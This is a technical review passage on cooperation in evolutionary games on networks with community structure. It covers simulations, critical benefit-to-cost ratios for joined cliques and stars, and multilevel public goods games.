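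These attacks are severe because the players always copy the best earner and the cooperators have never faced defectors. In *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007) used a gentler test. Their network linked 942 scientists through the papers they had written together on genetic programming, a branch of computer science. Players copied in proportion to payoff differences, and the population first settled into a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Luthi and colleagues then reversed the strategy of a well-connected player from the majority and of every neighbour who shared it.

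At b = 1.5, where cooperation was high, some populations temporarily lost many cooperators, but all tended to return to their earlier level. At b = 1.7 and 1.9, cooperation fluctuated more but still tended to recover. Cooperators in a settled population have already survived next to defectors, so they are likely to occupy well-protected positions. The collapse of the email network therefore does not show that one corrupted player would destroy cooperation that had developed alongside defectors.

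### Communities that settle on one strategy

Luthi and colleagues also found that tightly linked communities consisted mostly of players with the same strategy, and that cooperators tended to hold the best-connected positions. A lone cooperator in a community of defectors kept switching strategies. It usually copied one of the defectors around it, then returned to cooperation when it happened to compare itself with a cooperator outside the community who had a high payoff.

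Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2008), in *Cooperation and community structure in social networks*, extended this work to artificial social networks as well as real ones. They describe the strategies as concentrating in the existing communities, where cooperators survive because they have more links to other cooperators. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, found at least as much cooperation on artificial networks with realistic social features as on scale-free networks, and this cooperation persisted under several copying rules.

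In the coauthorship network studied in Luthi and colleagues' 2007 paper, cooperators gather in communities, but so do defectors. The paper does not compare the network with a randomised copy, so it cannot show whether the communities raised cooperation. The well-connected scientists might have sustained it without them.

Most studies set the payoff for mutual defection to zero, but Luthi and colleagues raised it as high as 1 in their simulations and found that it strongly affected cooperation. At b = 1.3, about 73% of players cooperated when the payoff was 0.1, but only about 15% did when it was 0.2. In the artificial networks, Lozano and colleagues tested only a payoff of 0.01, which made little difference. The high levels of cooperation they found might not hold with a more realistic payoff for mutual defection.

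### Two papers with opposite titles

In 2014, two groups directly studied how communities affect cooperation and reached opposite conclusions. In *Community structure inhibits cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Wu, Hou and colleagues concluded that communities usually inhibit cooperation, and they attributed this to shared neighbours. They defined a "common neighbour coefficient" and found that cooperation was higher when this coefficient was lower. Networks with communities usually had a higher coefficient than random networks with the same numbers of players and links.

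Wu, Rong and Yang (2014), in *Community structure benefits the fixation of cooperation under strong selection*, compared a real network with shuffled copies. It consisted of 379 scientists who studied networks, joined by 914 links between coauthors. In each round, every position on the network went to the strategy of either its current player or a neighbour. The chance of each was proportional to fitness, defined as

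F = 1 − w + wP,

where P is the player's payoff and w the selection strength. Suppose a cooperator has a payoff of 4 and a defector a payoff of 0. At w = 0.01, their fitnesses are 1.03 and 0.99, so the cooperator's advantage is about 4%. At w = 1, the fitnesses are 4 and 0, and the defector's strategy cannot spread at all.

Wu, Rong and Yang ran the game 100,000 times for each setting. Each run started with about half the players cooperating and ended when one strategy had taken over. They call the share of runs won by cooperation a fixation probability, but with so many cooperators at the start, its baseline is one half instead of 1/N. In the published version, *Impact of heterogeneous activity and community structure on the evolutionary success* (2015), they use five times as many runs and call the measure a winning probability.

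They also varied how scientists were chosen for a game, either giving everyone an equal chance or making the chance proportional to a scientist's activity, measured by the number of papers they had coauthored.

| | Weak selection (w = 0.01) | Strong selection (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely to play | Almost no difference between original and copy | Cooperation wins more often on the original |
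| Active scientists play more | Cooperation wins less often on the original | Cooperation wins more often on the original |

Wu, Rong and Yang argue that under strong selection, a community of cooperators gives its members steady payoffs that help them resist defectors, and it can later serve as a base from which cooperation spreads. Under weak selection, they explain, these payoffs hardly matter, while the community's boundaries keep cooperation from spreading. But the boundaries cannot do much harm by themselves, since the original network and its randomised copy gave nearly the same results when everyone was equally likely to play. The harm appeared only when games were concentrated among active scientists.

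Uneven activity could similarly hinder or help cooperation. Under weak selection, it always reduced the chance that cooperation would win. Under strong selection, it reduced this chance when the cost of cooperating was below about 7.8% of the benefit and raised it when the cost was higher. At these higher costs, a few communities of very active scientists could sustain cooperation because their members played often and mostly with one another.

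Wu, Rong and Yang object that Wu, Hou and colleagues tested networks made of just two random networks joined by a few links, which are poor models of real social systems. The objection is reasonable, because such a network has two very large communities and no real hubs, and its linked players share few neighbours. If 1,000 players have ten links each on average, two linked players share about 0.1 neighbours in a single random network and 0.2 in one made of two halves, far fewer than in real communities.

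But the objection limits the result of Wu, Hou and colleagues without refuting it. Both 2014 results could be correct for the networks they covered, because they fit the pattern in *Structural heterogeneity mediates the effect of community structure on cooperation*. There, communities reduced cooperation when players had similar numbers of links, as in the two joined random networks, and increased it when the numbers were very unequal, as among the coauthors.

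Unlike a shuffled copy, an ordinary random network with the same total number of links does not preserve each player's number of links. When the original network has hubs, comparing it with an ordinary random network therefore mixes the effects of communities and hubs. This matters less for two joined random networks, because they have no hubs.

Wu, Rong and Yang go too far in concluding that communities always promote cooperation under strong selection. They tested one real network and one artificial network of 400 players in 15 communities, which gave similar results. They also tested only low temptations. In their rescaled donation game the temptation is 1 + c/B, and c/B went up to only about 0.24. In this range, the email network of Lozano and colleagues also had more cooperation than its randomised copy, but the PGP network had less. At high temptations the email network had less cooperation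 than its copy, even though players imitated the best earner, which is a very strong form of selection.

The rescaling causes another problem because payoffs accumulate and players have different numbers of links. At c/B = 0.15, a defecting hub that plays 30 games with other defectors earns 4.5, more than a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours. In the original donation game, the hub would earn nothing. Comparing the real networks with their shuffled copies is still fair because both use the same payoffs, but the numerical results apply only to the rescaled game.

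Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, propose a remedy that, unlike averaging, keeps the advantage of hubs. From each game's payoff they subtract the minimum that a player can guarantee itself, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff for mutual defection. The defecting hub again earns nothing, while a cooperating hub still profits from having many cooperating neighbours. With these payoffs, they still found considerable cooperation on networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of links.

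### Strategies that respond to the past

In the models so far, players cooperate with all their neighbours or with none, and they ignore how a neighbour has behaved. But people often cooperate only with those who have cooperated before. When players remember past behaviour, communities can matter in a different way, because members meet repeatedly and hear about one another.

A simple strategy with memory consists of three probabilities of cooperating: in the first round (trust), after the partner has cooperated (reciprocity) and after the partner has defected (forgiveness). In simulations on 21 small networks, most with 24 players, all three evolved to higher levels on networks with higher modularity. Compared with a network linking every player to every other, forgiveness rose by up to 139%, reciprocity by about half and trust by about a fifth. This may be because forgiving players are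 easy to exploit, and community boundaries limit how many defectors can reach them.

However, modularity is not clearly the cause, because the networks were not shuffled copies of each other, and those with high modularity also tended to have fewer links and fewer triangles. The most forgiving players evolved on a small Barabási–Albert network, which has no built-in communities. Its modularity was about 0.6 because sparse networks can be divided into groups quite well even when their links are random.

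In *Stable cooperation in changing environments*, O'Riordan and Sorensen (2008) varied the separation of communities more directly. They placed 800 players on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and divided the grid into blocks. Neighbours in the same block always played together, while neighbours in different blocks did so with a probability between 0.1 and 1. In each group game, a player chose a first move and then cooperated only if enough of the group had cooperated in the previous round.

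In two-round games, cooperation became established if the blocks were well separated and collapsed if they were not separated at all. In four-round games, it became established at every level of separation. Memory can therefore partly substitute for community structure, because defectors in longer games have more time to lose the cooperation of others.

Two features of the model might make separation between blocks look more useful than it otherwise would. First, each cooperator paid a cost of 3 to add 5 to a pot shared by the group, and got back 1 of that 5 in a group of five but 1.67 in a group of three. Weaker links between blocks made the groups at their borders smaller, which lowered the net cost of cooperating there. Second, players occasionally looked two steps away for more successful strategies, so strategies could spread from a prosperous block to its neighbours. With well-separated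 blocks and three-round games, cooperation stayed high even when up to 10% of players had their strategies randomly altered each generation.

If players judge others by reputation, separate communities can create another problem, polarisation. Santos, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Social Network Interventions to Prevent Reciprocity-driven Polarization*, simulated 1,000 players in eight communities, with an average of six links per player. They connected each pair of communities with the same kind of swap used in shuffling. They took one link from each community and swapped the ends, which turned two internal links into two links between the communities. One swap per pair produces 56 links between communities, about 2% of the total, and more swaps produce more.

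The players played the donation game with B = 5 and c = 1. Each regarded others as good or bad and followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, help only the good, or help only the bad. After each game, one of the donor's neighbours judged the donor's decision and passed the verdict on to its own neighbours. Under a rule called stern judging, donors earn a good reputation if they help someone good or refuse to help someone bad, and a bad reputation otherwise.

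Santos and colleagues measured local cooperation as the share of cooperative acts between linked players. They measured global cooperation as the share of the whole population that would cooperate with a typical player, linked or not. When communities had few links between them, stern judging led to high local but low global cooperation, because players helped members of their own community but would have refused most outsiders. If every player could count on cooperation from its own community and nobody else, global cooperation would be about 12.5%.

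This happens because communities with little contact can come to apply the labels "good" and "bad" differently. Under stern judging, helping an outsider whom the community considers bad damages the helper's reputation. With more exchanges between communities, opinions and strategies spread enough to restore global cooperation. Other rules, such as judging players only by whether they had helped, led to less cooperation within communities, but high overall cooperation required fewer links between them.

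Most other studies of games on networks measure only cooperation between linked players. By that measure, the divided population would count as a success, because nearly all of its links are within communities.

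## The critical benefit-to-cost ratio when communities are joined

Comparing a real network with its shuffled copy takes new simulations for every network. Under weak selection, researchers can instead calculate exactly how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for selection to favor it. Allen and colleagues found a method that works on any network, for the donation game with death-birth updating and averaged payoffs. Later work applied it to communities and found that links between them can make cooperation possible where it would otherwise be impossible. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding of more cooperation with fewer such links, because the two results compare different things.

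### Tracing strategies back in time

The method starts from the case without selection, in which a player who updates copies a random neighbour. Tracing a player's strategy back in time leads to the neighbour it last copied, then to the player whom that neighbour had copied, and so on. This path is a random walk, since each step leads to a random neighbour.

Two players' strategies give two such walks. Once the walks meet, both players have inherited their strategy from the same ancestor, so they must be playing the same one. Let τ(i, j) be the average time until walks from players i and j meet, if one of the two walkers, chosen at random, takes a step at each tick of the clock. This time is 0 if i and j are the same player. Otherwise it is

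τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ between j and each neighbour of i) + ½ × (average of τ between i and each neighbour of j).

Each pair of players has one such equation, so a network of 100 players has 4,950 equations, which a computer can solve together. Allen and colleagues show that τ(i, j) is also the average total time that i and j spend with different strategies when a single cooperator appears at a random position and the process runs until one strategy takes over.

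The next step is to average these times over pairs of players at the two ends of a random walk. The walk starts from a player chosen with probability proportional to its number of links. The average meeting times for walks of one, two and three steps are t₁, t₂ and t₃. If a walk of two or three steps ends where it began, the meeting time is 0.

Weak selection then enters as a small correction. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's rivals for a vacant place are two steps away, so selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more on average than a player two steps away. The cooperator always pays the cost, while the rival pays it only when it cooperates too, so the cooperator's extra cost is proportional to c × t₂. In return, the cooperator has more cooperating neighbours. Its own neighbours are one step away and the rival's are three steps away, so its extra benefit is proportional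 to B × (t₃ − t₁). The benefit outweighs the cost when B/c exceeds

(B/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the rival is more likely than the cooperator to have cooperating neighbours. The critical ratio is then negative, and raising the benefit makes selection disfavour cooperation more strongly. On such networks selection can favour spite, which is lowering one's own payoff to harm others.

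### The formula for equal numbers of links

Allen and colleagues also put the formula into a form that is easier to use by hand. Two walkers now start at the same player i, and the remeeting time τᵢ is the average time until they meet again. Let pᵢ be the probability that a walk from i is back at i after two steps, and πᵢ the player's number of links divided by the total over all players. Then

(B/c)* = (Σ πᵢτᵢ − 2) / (Σ πᵢpᵢτᵢ − 2).

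When all N players have k neighbours, every remeeting time equals N and every pᵢ equals 1/k, which gives

(B/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

With 100 players, the critical ratio is 4.3 for four neighbours, 12.3 for ten and 196 for forty. It is infinite for fifty neighbours and negative above that, so cooperation can succeed only if each player is linked to less than half the population.

In the extreme case of a complete graph, everyone is linked to everyone else, so k = N − 1 and the formula gives a critical ratio of −(N − 1). The meeting times give the same result. With five players, two walkers at different positions take 4 ticks on average to meet, so t₁ = 4. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/4, so t₂ = 3. A three-step walk returns with probability 3/16, so t₃ = 3.25. The critical ratio is therefore 3/(3.25 − 4) = −4. Cooperation fails here because a cooperator helps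 all of its rivals but never itself.

When all players have the same number of links, the critical ratio depends only on N and k. Two connected networks of 1,000 players in which every player has ten links therefore have the same critical ratio, even if one consists of tight groups and the other is random. The weak-selection formula also gives them the same fixation probability, so McAvoy and Allen's caution that critical ratios can rank networks misleadingly does not apply to this pair. Under these rules, communities can affect a lone cooperator's prospects only if players have unequal numbers of links or if creating the communities changes N or k.

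When players have unequal numbers of links, the arrangement of the links affects the critical ratio. Allen and colleagues calculated the ratio for all 112 connected networks of six players and found some that had the same numbers of links but different critical ratios. They also examined 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. The ratio was positive on 71% of them, and on those it always exceeded the average number of links.

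### Joining cliques

*Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to study what happens when separate groups become connected. The simplest group it considers is a clique, in which all n players are linked to one another. A clique on its own is a complete graph, so selection never favours cooperation in it. The table gives the dominant part of each formula for large cliques, with an example for cliques of 100.

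| Structure | Critical ratio for large n | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One clique | −(n − 1) | Never favoured |
| Two cliques, one direct link | n² | 10,000 |
| Two cliques, one go-between | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
| Two cliques, two go-betweens in a row | 4n | 400 |
| Two cliques, chain of five go-betweens | n | 100 |
| Ring of L cliques, L above 2 | nL/(L − 2) | 300 for L = 3, 125 for L = 10 |
| L cliques around one go-between, L above 2 | nL/(L − 2) | 300 for L = 3, 125 for L = 10 |

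Joining two cliques can help cooperation because cooperation crosses the link between them more easily than defection does. Suppose everyone in one clique of 100 cooperates and everyone in the other defects. When the defector at the link updates, its 99 neighbours inside its clique earn nothing, while the cooperator across the link earns 0.99B − c on average. When the cooperator at the link updates instead, its 99 fellow cooperators earn B − c, while the defector across the link earns B/100. Inside a clique that contains both strategies, defectors still have the advantage, so the necessary benefit remains high.

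The formula for equal numbers of links explains most of the table. L sparsely connected cliques contain Ln players, nearly all with about n links. Setting N = Ln and k = n gives roughly nL/(L − 2), the expression Fotouhi and colleagues found for the ring and for the cliques around a go-between. With two cliques, each player is linked to about half the population, and at exactly half, the formula's ratio becomes infinite. Small differences between players then decide the outcome, and the ratio grows with n² instead of n.

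Two adjacent go-betweens help much more than one because each has just two links, so they choose each other half the time. A single go-between is linked only to players with about 100 links each, who rarely copy it. Allen and colleagues found more generally that strong ties between pairs favour cooperation. In one of their examples, each player has a much stronger link to one partner than to its other neighbours, and the critical ratio approaches 1 as the weight of that link increases.

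Fotouhi and colleagues also arranged cliques in a hierarchy, as in a bureaucracy, and report that the critical ratio again grows in proportion to the size of the cliques. If the hierarchy contains only cliques of equal size with a few links between them, the estimate above should apply. The critical ratio would then depend on the number of cliques but depend little on the number of levels in the hierarchy.

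Less regular groups gave similar results. In one artificial network of 100 players, the three communities had 10, 23 and 67 members. Only the largest had a positive critical ratio, about 99, while the ratio for the whole network was about 35. Fotouhi and colleagues also studied four real friendship networks, from two classes of schoolchildren, a high school and a karate club. They divided each network into communities and found that the whole network had a better ratio than any of its communities.

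These comparisons do not isolate the effect of community structure, because the whole network also has more players than any of its parts. In the formula for networks where every player has k links, a larger population lowers a positive critical ratio even if k stays the same and there are no communities. Comparing each friendship network with a shuffled copy would show whether its communities have an effect beyond that of population size.

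### Joining stars

On a single star, selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. When a leaf updates, it can copy only the hub, so payoffs make no difference. When the hub updates, its leaves compete to be copied. They all receive the same benefit, or none, from the hub, so a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower than a defecting leaf's by the cost c.

Linking the hubs of two large, equal stars lowers the critical ratio to 5/2. Each hub now occasionally compares its leaves with the other hub. A cooperating hub with cooperating leaves earns B − c on average, whereas the leaves of a defecting hub earn nothing if they defect. Hubs spread cooperation in a similar way in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, although payoffs here are averaged and selection is weak. Playing more games is therefore not essential to a hub's influence.

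The ratio is higher if the stars differ greatly in size. When one has α times as many leaves as the other, the ratio is (8 + α + 1/α)/4, or about 4.5 for α = 10. Connecting the hubs through a go-between also raises the ratio, from 5/2 to 3 for equal stars, whereas go-betweens lowered it for cliques.

With more stars, Fotouhi and colleagues could compare a steep hierarchy with a flatter one. In the steep version, a top player has links to s hubs, each with a very large number of leaves. The critical ratio of this "star of stars" is 2 + 1/(s − 1), which approaches 2 as the number of hubs grows. In the flatter version, there is no top player and the s hubs form a ring. The ratio is then

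(3s − 1) / (2s − 2),

which approaches 3/2. With ten hubs, the star of stars requires a benefit of about 2.1 times the cost, and the ring about 1.6 times. Since players in the ring of stars have about two links on average, this is one of the rare large networks whose critical ratio is below the average number of links.

This result may have an explanation other than Vukov and Szabó's view that a hierarchy needs links between equals. Direct links between hubs that have followers of their own seem to matter, whether or not the hubs are at the same level. In another structure in the same paper, a central hub has its own leaves and is linked directly to the other hubs. If it has as many leaves as each of the others, the critical ratio is the same as in a ring with the same total number of hubs. Allen and colleagues had found the same expression when every hub is linked to every other. In the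 star of stars, by contrast, the top player has few followers compared with the hubs below it and mainly connects them to each other.

Adding depth to a hierarchy also had little effect in the one comparison available. The critical ratio is 28/11, or about 2.55, for a hub with many arms of two players each, and about 2.56 for arms of three. These structures have no links between arms, so the result is only weak evidence about the stacked lattices, where Vukov and Szabó found an optimum of four layers.

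A larger group at the top makes cooperation harder. Fotouhi and colleagues considered networks in which core players are linked to one another and to everyone in a very large periphery. When two such networks are joined through one member of each core, the critical ratio is about four times the number of players in a core, minus 3/2. The ratio is 2.5 for a core of one, which makes each network a star, and 38.5 for a core of ten.

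### Random communities

Because real communities are neither cliques nor stars, *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) studies a population in which each of N players is randomly assigned to one of m communities. Two players are linked with probability p if they are in the same community and q if they are in different ones.

The exact method becomes slow on large networks, so they replaced every remeeting time with the average. Let k be the average number of links, and let v be the average of the squared number of links, divided by k². If everyone has the same number of links, v is 1. The approximation is

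(B/c)* ≈ (N − 2v) / (N/k − 2v), where k = (N − 1) × [p/m + q(1 − 1/m)].

The approximation differed from the exact value by less than 1% on networks of only 40 players. *Evolution of Cooperation on Large Networks with Community Structure*, a later manuscript of the same work by Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, also reports close agreement on ten types of random network. The approximation is less accurate on extreme structures. For two large stars with linked hubs, for example, it gives a critical ratio of 3 instead of 5/2.

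Readers who use either version should be careful with one step. The equations for the fixation probability, numbered 10, 14 and 15 in both, have the benefit and the cost the wrong way round. The corrected approximation is

1/N + (δ/2N) × [B(N/(vk) − 2) − c(N/v − 2)].

Equations 11 and 16, which give the critical ratio, match those of Allen and colleagues, so the error does not affect the results below.

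For 100 players in dense communities (p = 0.8), with q close to 0, Fotouhi and colleagues obtain a critical ratio of about 200 for two communities and about 33 for four. In both cases the communities are too dense to support cooperation by themselves. The next table uses the fuller formula above, which gives slightly lower values when q is near 0.

| Probability q of a link between communities | Average links, two communities | Critical ratio | Average links, four communities | Critical ratio |
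|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40 | 190 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 420 | 27 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 50 | About 13,000 | 35 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 54 | Negative | 42 | 276 |
| 0.5 | 64 | Negative | 57 | Negative |

Links between communities thus help only as long as they are rare enough. In a large population, the critical ratio becomes negative when q exceeds approximately

q̂ = (m − 2p) / (2(m − 1)).

For p = 0.8, this limit is 0.2 with two communities and 0.4 with four. Fotouhi and colleagues present it as a critical probability of links between communities. More simply, it is the point at which the average player has links to half the population, since substituting q̂ into the formula for k gives almost exactly N/2. A random network without communities reaches its own limit at the same density.

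The approximation depends on the communities only through how many links players have. A shuffled copy of the network would have the same N, k and v, and so the same approximate critical ratio. Since the approximation is accurate for this model, it appears that the sparse links rescue cooperation by joining small, dense groups into a population that is sparse overall. The boundaries between the communities have little separate effect.

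### No links, a few links and many links

The claim that joining groups helps cooperation is compatible with the claim that fewer links between groups help it, because the first compares a few links with none and the second compares a few links with many. Fotouhi and colleagues make the first comparison when they join two cliques. A single clique of 100 has a critical ratio of −99, and the first link between two such cliques makes the ratio positive. Each additional link gives players more neighbours without adding anyone to the population. In the table above, the critical ratio for four communities rises from 32 to 276 as q goes from near 0 to 0.3.

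Allen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with islands. Links between players on the same island had weight 1, and links between players on different islands had a smaller weight. For a given number of islands, cooperation did best when the islands were equal in size and the links between them were very weak.

Extra links tend to hinder cooperation even when they don't join communities. *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2022) examined the effect of adding or removing a single link in a connected network. Removing a link lowered the critical ratio in most cases, and adding one tended to raise it. The first link between separate groups is an exception, because without it no strategy could take over the whole population.

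Meng and Masuda also looked for a quick way to identify the best link to remove, because recalculating the critical ratio for each possible removal is slow. They give every link an adjustable weight and work out how the ratio begins to change when one link's weight changes slightly. In a network of 100 players, such a change affects only 394 of the 10,000 rows in their system of equations, so most of the original solution remains usable. The method predicted reasonably well which removals would help cooperation most, but it predicted the effect of new links poorly, evidently because creating a link at full strength is too large a change for this kind of estimate.

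The same distinction between baselines helps reconcile two results on hubs. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* reported that weaker ties between hubs promote cooperation under weak selection, whereas joining the hubs of two stars lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2. The first result concerns networks that are already connected, while in the second, the tie between the hubs is the only connection between the two stars.

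None of this explains what Chen and colleagues found when links between communities replaced links inside them. On a network where everyone has the same number of links, this replacement would not change the critical ratio. Their networks had hubs, and their simulations used strong selection and accumulated payoffs, so the effect probably comes from how hubs interact across community boundaries.

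### Large benefits and weak selection

The formulas are exact only as selection strength approaches zero. Allen and colleagues tested them in simulations with 100 players, at a selection strength where the cost of cooperating reduced a player's chance of being copied by about 2.5%, close to the cost biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The predicted critical ratios were still very accurate.

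That test is less reassuring for large cliques, because weak selection requires all payoffs, including the benefit, to have small effects. If B must be 10,000 times c, as for two cliques of 100 with a direct link, even a cost that changes a player's weight in the competition by 0.01% comes with a benefit that can double it. The result then shows that cooperation is possible in principle, but gives little guidance about groups of realistic size. Fotouhi and colleagues make the related point that a ratio growing with n² may be impractical. Stars avoid the problem because their ratios remain small however many leaves they have.

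### Other ways of copying

Changing the copying rule can remove the benefit of joining communities entirely. Most simulations in the previous sections had players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. In their review of mathematical methods, Wang and colleagues give the general condition for cooperation under rules of this kind when selection is weak. Inserting the averaged payoffs of the donation game turns it into

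B × (t₂ − t₁) > c × t₁.

On any network where players have no links to themselves, t₂ is 1 less than t₁. The left side of the condition is therefore negative and the right side positive, so it never holds. Under the noisy rule, no number of links between communities can make selection favour a lone cooperator at weak selection. This is because a cooperator helps the neighbour it is compared with.

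This negative result depends on averaged payoffs. With accumulated payoffs, the condition differs on networks where some players have more links than others. Allen and colleagues derive a formula for accumulated payoffs under death-birth updating, and others for random changes of strategy and for populations whose members play with one set of neighbours and copy another.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games in which the players' actions can change which game they play next. Ordinary pairwise games require only the meeting times of two walks, but this extension also uses three walks. Wang and colleagues explain that a third walk can be necessary when payoffs depend on combinations of strategies. Two walks are enough for public goods games with a fixed enhancement factor, because each contribution adds the same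 amount to the pot.

Other extensions in their review cover networks that change over time, players who belong to several networks at once, and players who change strategy when their income falls below what they aspire to. A new payoff rule can reuse the existing equations for how strategies spread, but a new copying rule requires researchers to derive the conditions again. Population size remains a constraint, and the largest network that Wang and colleagues know to have been solved exactly has about 5,000 players.

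### How long it takes

A critical ratio also doesn't show how long a strategy takes to spread, which matters most when links between communities are rare. Suppose two cliques of 100 are joined by one link, one clique cooperates and the other defects, and selection is negligible. In each round, the time in which each player updates once on average, each of the two linked players has about a 1% chance of copying the other. The copied strategy then has about a 1% chance of taking over the clique it has entered. A successful invasion therefore happens about once in 5,000 rounds, although a clique that contains both strategies usually settles on one of them within a few hundred.

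Placing two go-betweens between the cliques lowers the critical benefit-to-cost ratio from 10,000 to 400, but it also slows invasion. A strategy that starts to cross reaches the other clique only about a third as often, so an invasion takes roughly 15,000 rounds. The structure that most improves a cooperator's chance of eventually taking over may therefore leave the population divided for much longer.

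Such delays can become large in a related model from *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee, 2026). The links of the lattice stay the same, but cooperators on rich sites provide a larger benefit than those on poor sites. The paper compares lattices where rich and poor sites alternate with lattices where they form two large, separate regions.

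Separating the regions left the critical ratio unchanged and raised the fixation probability on a square lattice by at most about 4%. But when populations started with 10% cooperators, those with alternating sites soon reached full cooperation once the benefit was high enough, while many with separate regions still contained both strategies after a billion time steps. The regions differ in payoffs and not in how players are linked, so the model is only an analogy for communities. It does show that a structure can delay the outcome by orders of magnitude while barely changing which strategy wins.

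## Public goods games played at several levels at once

Links between communities let strategies spread, but in the models with cliques and stars, only the few players who hold those links gain or lose directly from what other communities do. When communities also share a public good, as villages with their own wells might share a river, a defector can exploit people in other communities whom they never meet.

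### Pools within pools

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation in multilevel public goods games with community structures*, modelled games played at several levels of nested communities. Every m1 players form a community, every m2 communities form a larger one, and so on until one community contains the whole population. In their illustration, five players form a community, three communities form a group of 15, and two such groups make up the population of 30, giving three levels, or group sizes.

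A cooperator contributes c once, to the pool of its smallest community. A share k1 of this contribution stays there, is multiplied by the enhancement factor r1 and is split equally among all m1 members. The remaining share, 1 − k1, moves up to the pool of the larger community. If there are more levels, part of it moves up again.

Wang and colleagues used two levels for their figures, with 20 communities of 20 players, c = 0.8, k1 = 0.5 and r1 = 3. Half of each contribution goes to the community's local pool, and the other half goes to a pool that all 400 players share equally. Counting only the local pool, if everyone in a community cooperates, each member contributes 0.8 and gets 1.2 back, a gain of 0.4. If one member defects, everyone in the community gets 1.14, so the defector gains 1.14 and the others gain 0.34, a difference of exactly c.

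The product k1r1, here 1.5, is the amount that a fully cooperating community gets back locally for each unit its members contribute. Cooperation is possible in the two-level game only if this product exceeds 1.

Players copy one another by the noisy rule. Its selection strength, here called imitation strength, is w1 for two players in the same community and w2 for players in different communities. Players meet far more often within communities than between them.

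### A takeover in two stages

Mutants are players who switch strategy at random. Members of different communities meet so rarely that a mutant's strategy either takes over its community or disappears before any member meets an outsider. The members of a community therefore all use the same strategy nearly all the time, and a strategy must spread first inside a community and then from one community to the next.

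Defectors have an advantage inside a community, though at w1 = 0.1 it is small in any single meeting. A cooperator who considers copying a defector does so 52% of the time, and a defector who considers copying a cooperator does so 48% of the time. This bias accumulates over the many meetings a takeover requires, so a lone defector takes over a community of 20 with a probability of 9.6%, compared with 2.1% for a lone cooperator. In general, the defector's probability is larger by a factor of exp[w1c(m1 − 1)].

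Between communities, cooperators have the advantage if k1r1 exceeds 1. A member of a cooperating community earns c(k1r1 − 1) more than a member of a defecting one, or 0.4 in the example. The defector is exp[w2c(k1r1 − 1)] times as likely to copy the cooperator as the cooperator is to copy the defector. The new cooperator's strategy must still spread through its own community, and its chance of taking over is again only 2.1%.

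To convert a whole population of defectors, cooperation must take over m2 communities from within. It must cross between communities only m2 − 1 times, because a mutation supplies the first cooperator. Multiplying the factors for all these steps compares the fixation probability of a single cooperator with that of a single defector:

(cooperator's chance) / (defector's chance) = exp{c[w2(k1r1 − 1)(m2 − 1) − w1(m1 − 1)m2]}.

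Cooperation therefore beats defection when

w2(k1r1 − 1)(m2 − 1) > w1(m1 − 1)m2.

This inequality follows from dividing one of Wang and colleagues' two fixation formulas by the other, though they do not state it. The cost c affects how strongly one strategy is favored over the other, but not which one is favored.

With the values used in the paper's figures, the condition becomes w2 > 40w1. The odds change steeply around this threshold. When w1 = 0.1, the threshold is w2 = 4, and a lone cooperator is about 2,000 times less likely than a lone defector to take over the population at w2 = 3, but about 2,000 times more likely at w2 = 5.

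Cooperation needs a slightly higher w2 to be favoured by selection than to beat defection. At w2 = 4, both strategies have a fixation probability of 0.20%, below the 0.25% that either would have if payoffs had no effect. Cooperation's fixation probability rises above 0.25% when w2 reaches about 4.1.

### Why the ratio of imitation strengths matters

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation prevails if imitation is weak within communities or strong between them, and that defection prevails if both are strong. The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* instead describes the result as requiring both weak imitation within communities and strong imitation between them. The inequality explains both descriptions because it depends on the ratio of w2 to w1. It holds if w1 is close enough to zero for any fixed w2 above zero, or if w2 is large enough for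 any fixed w1. Even strong imitation at both levels can favour cooperation if w2 is more than 40 times w1.

That ratio becomes implausible once payoffs strongly influence copying within a community. At w1 = 1, a cooperator who considers copying a defector in its community does so 69% of the time, so players are not strictly imitating success. Yet w2 would have to exceed 40, and a defector considering a cooperator from another community would then have to fail to copy it only about once in nine million times.

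The next table shows how the required ratio changes when one feature of the example changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | w2/w1 must exceed |
|---|---|
| None (20 communities of 20, k1 = 0.5, r1 = 3) | 40 |
| 5 players per community | 8.4 |
| 40 players per community | 82 |
| 2 communities | 76 |
| 100 communities | 38.4 |
| 75% of contributions stay local | 16 |
| 40% of contributions stay local | 100 |
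| A third or less stays local | No ratio is enough |
| Any change to the higher pool's enhancement factor, r2 | 40 |

Larger communities make cooperation harder because each takeover from within involves more players and gives the defectors' advantage longer to accumulate. The cause cannot be a lower payoff from full cooperation, since in this model that payoff does not fall as communities grow. The number of communities matters much less because it enters only through the factor m2/(m2 − 1), which is 2 for two communities, 1.05 for twenty and never below 1.

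The higher pool's payouts have no effect on cooperation, because every player receives the same amount, including members of defecting communities, and so the payouts cancel out when two players compare payoffs. This holds even when the payouts are large. If r2 were 10 and everyone cooperated, the higher pool would give each player 4, ten times the net gain from the local pool, and the comparison would not change. Wang and colleagues do not list a value of r2 for their figures. Sending more money to the higher pool therefore hurts cooperation however productive that pool is, because it leaves less in the local pool, the only one that rewards cooperating communities.

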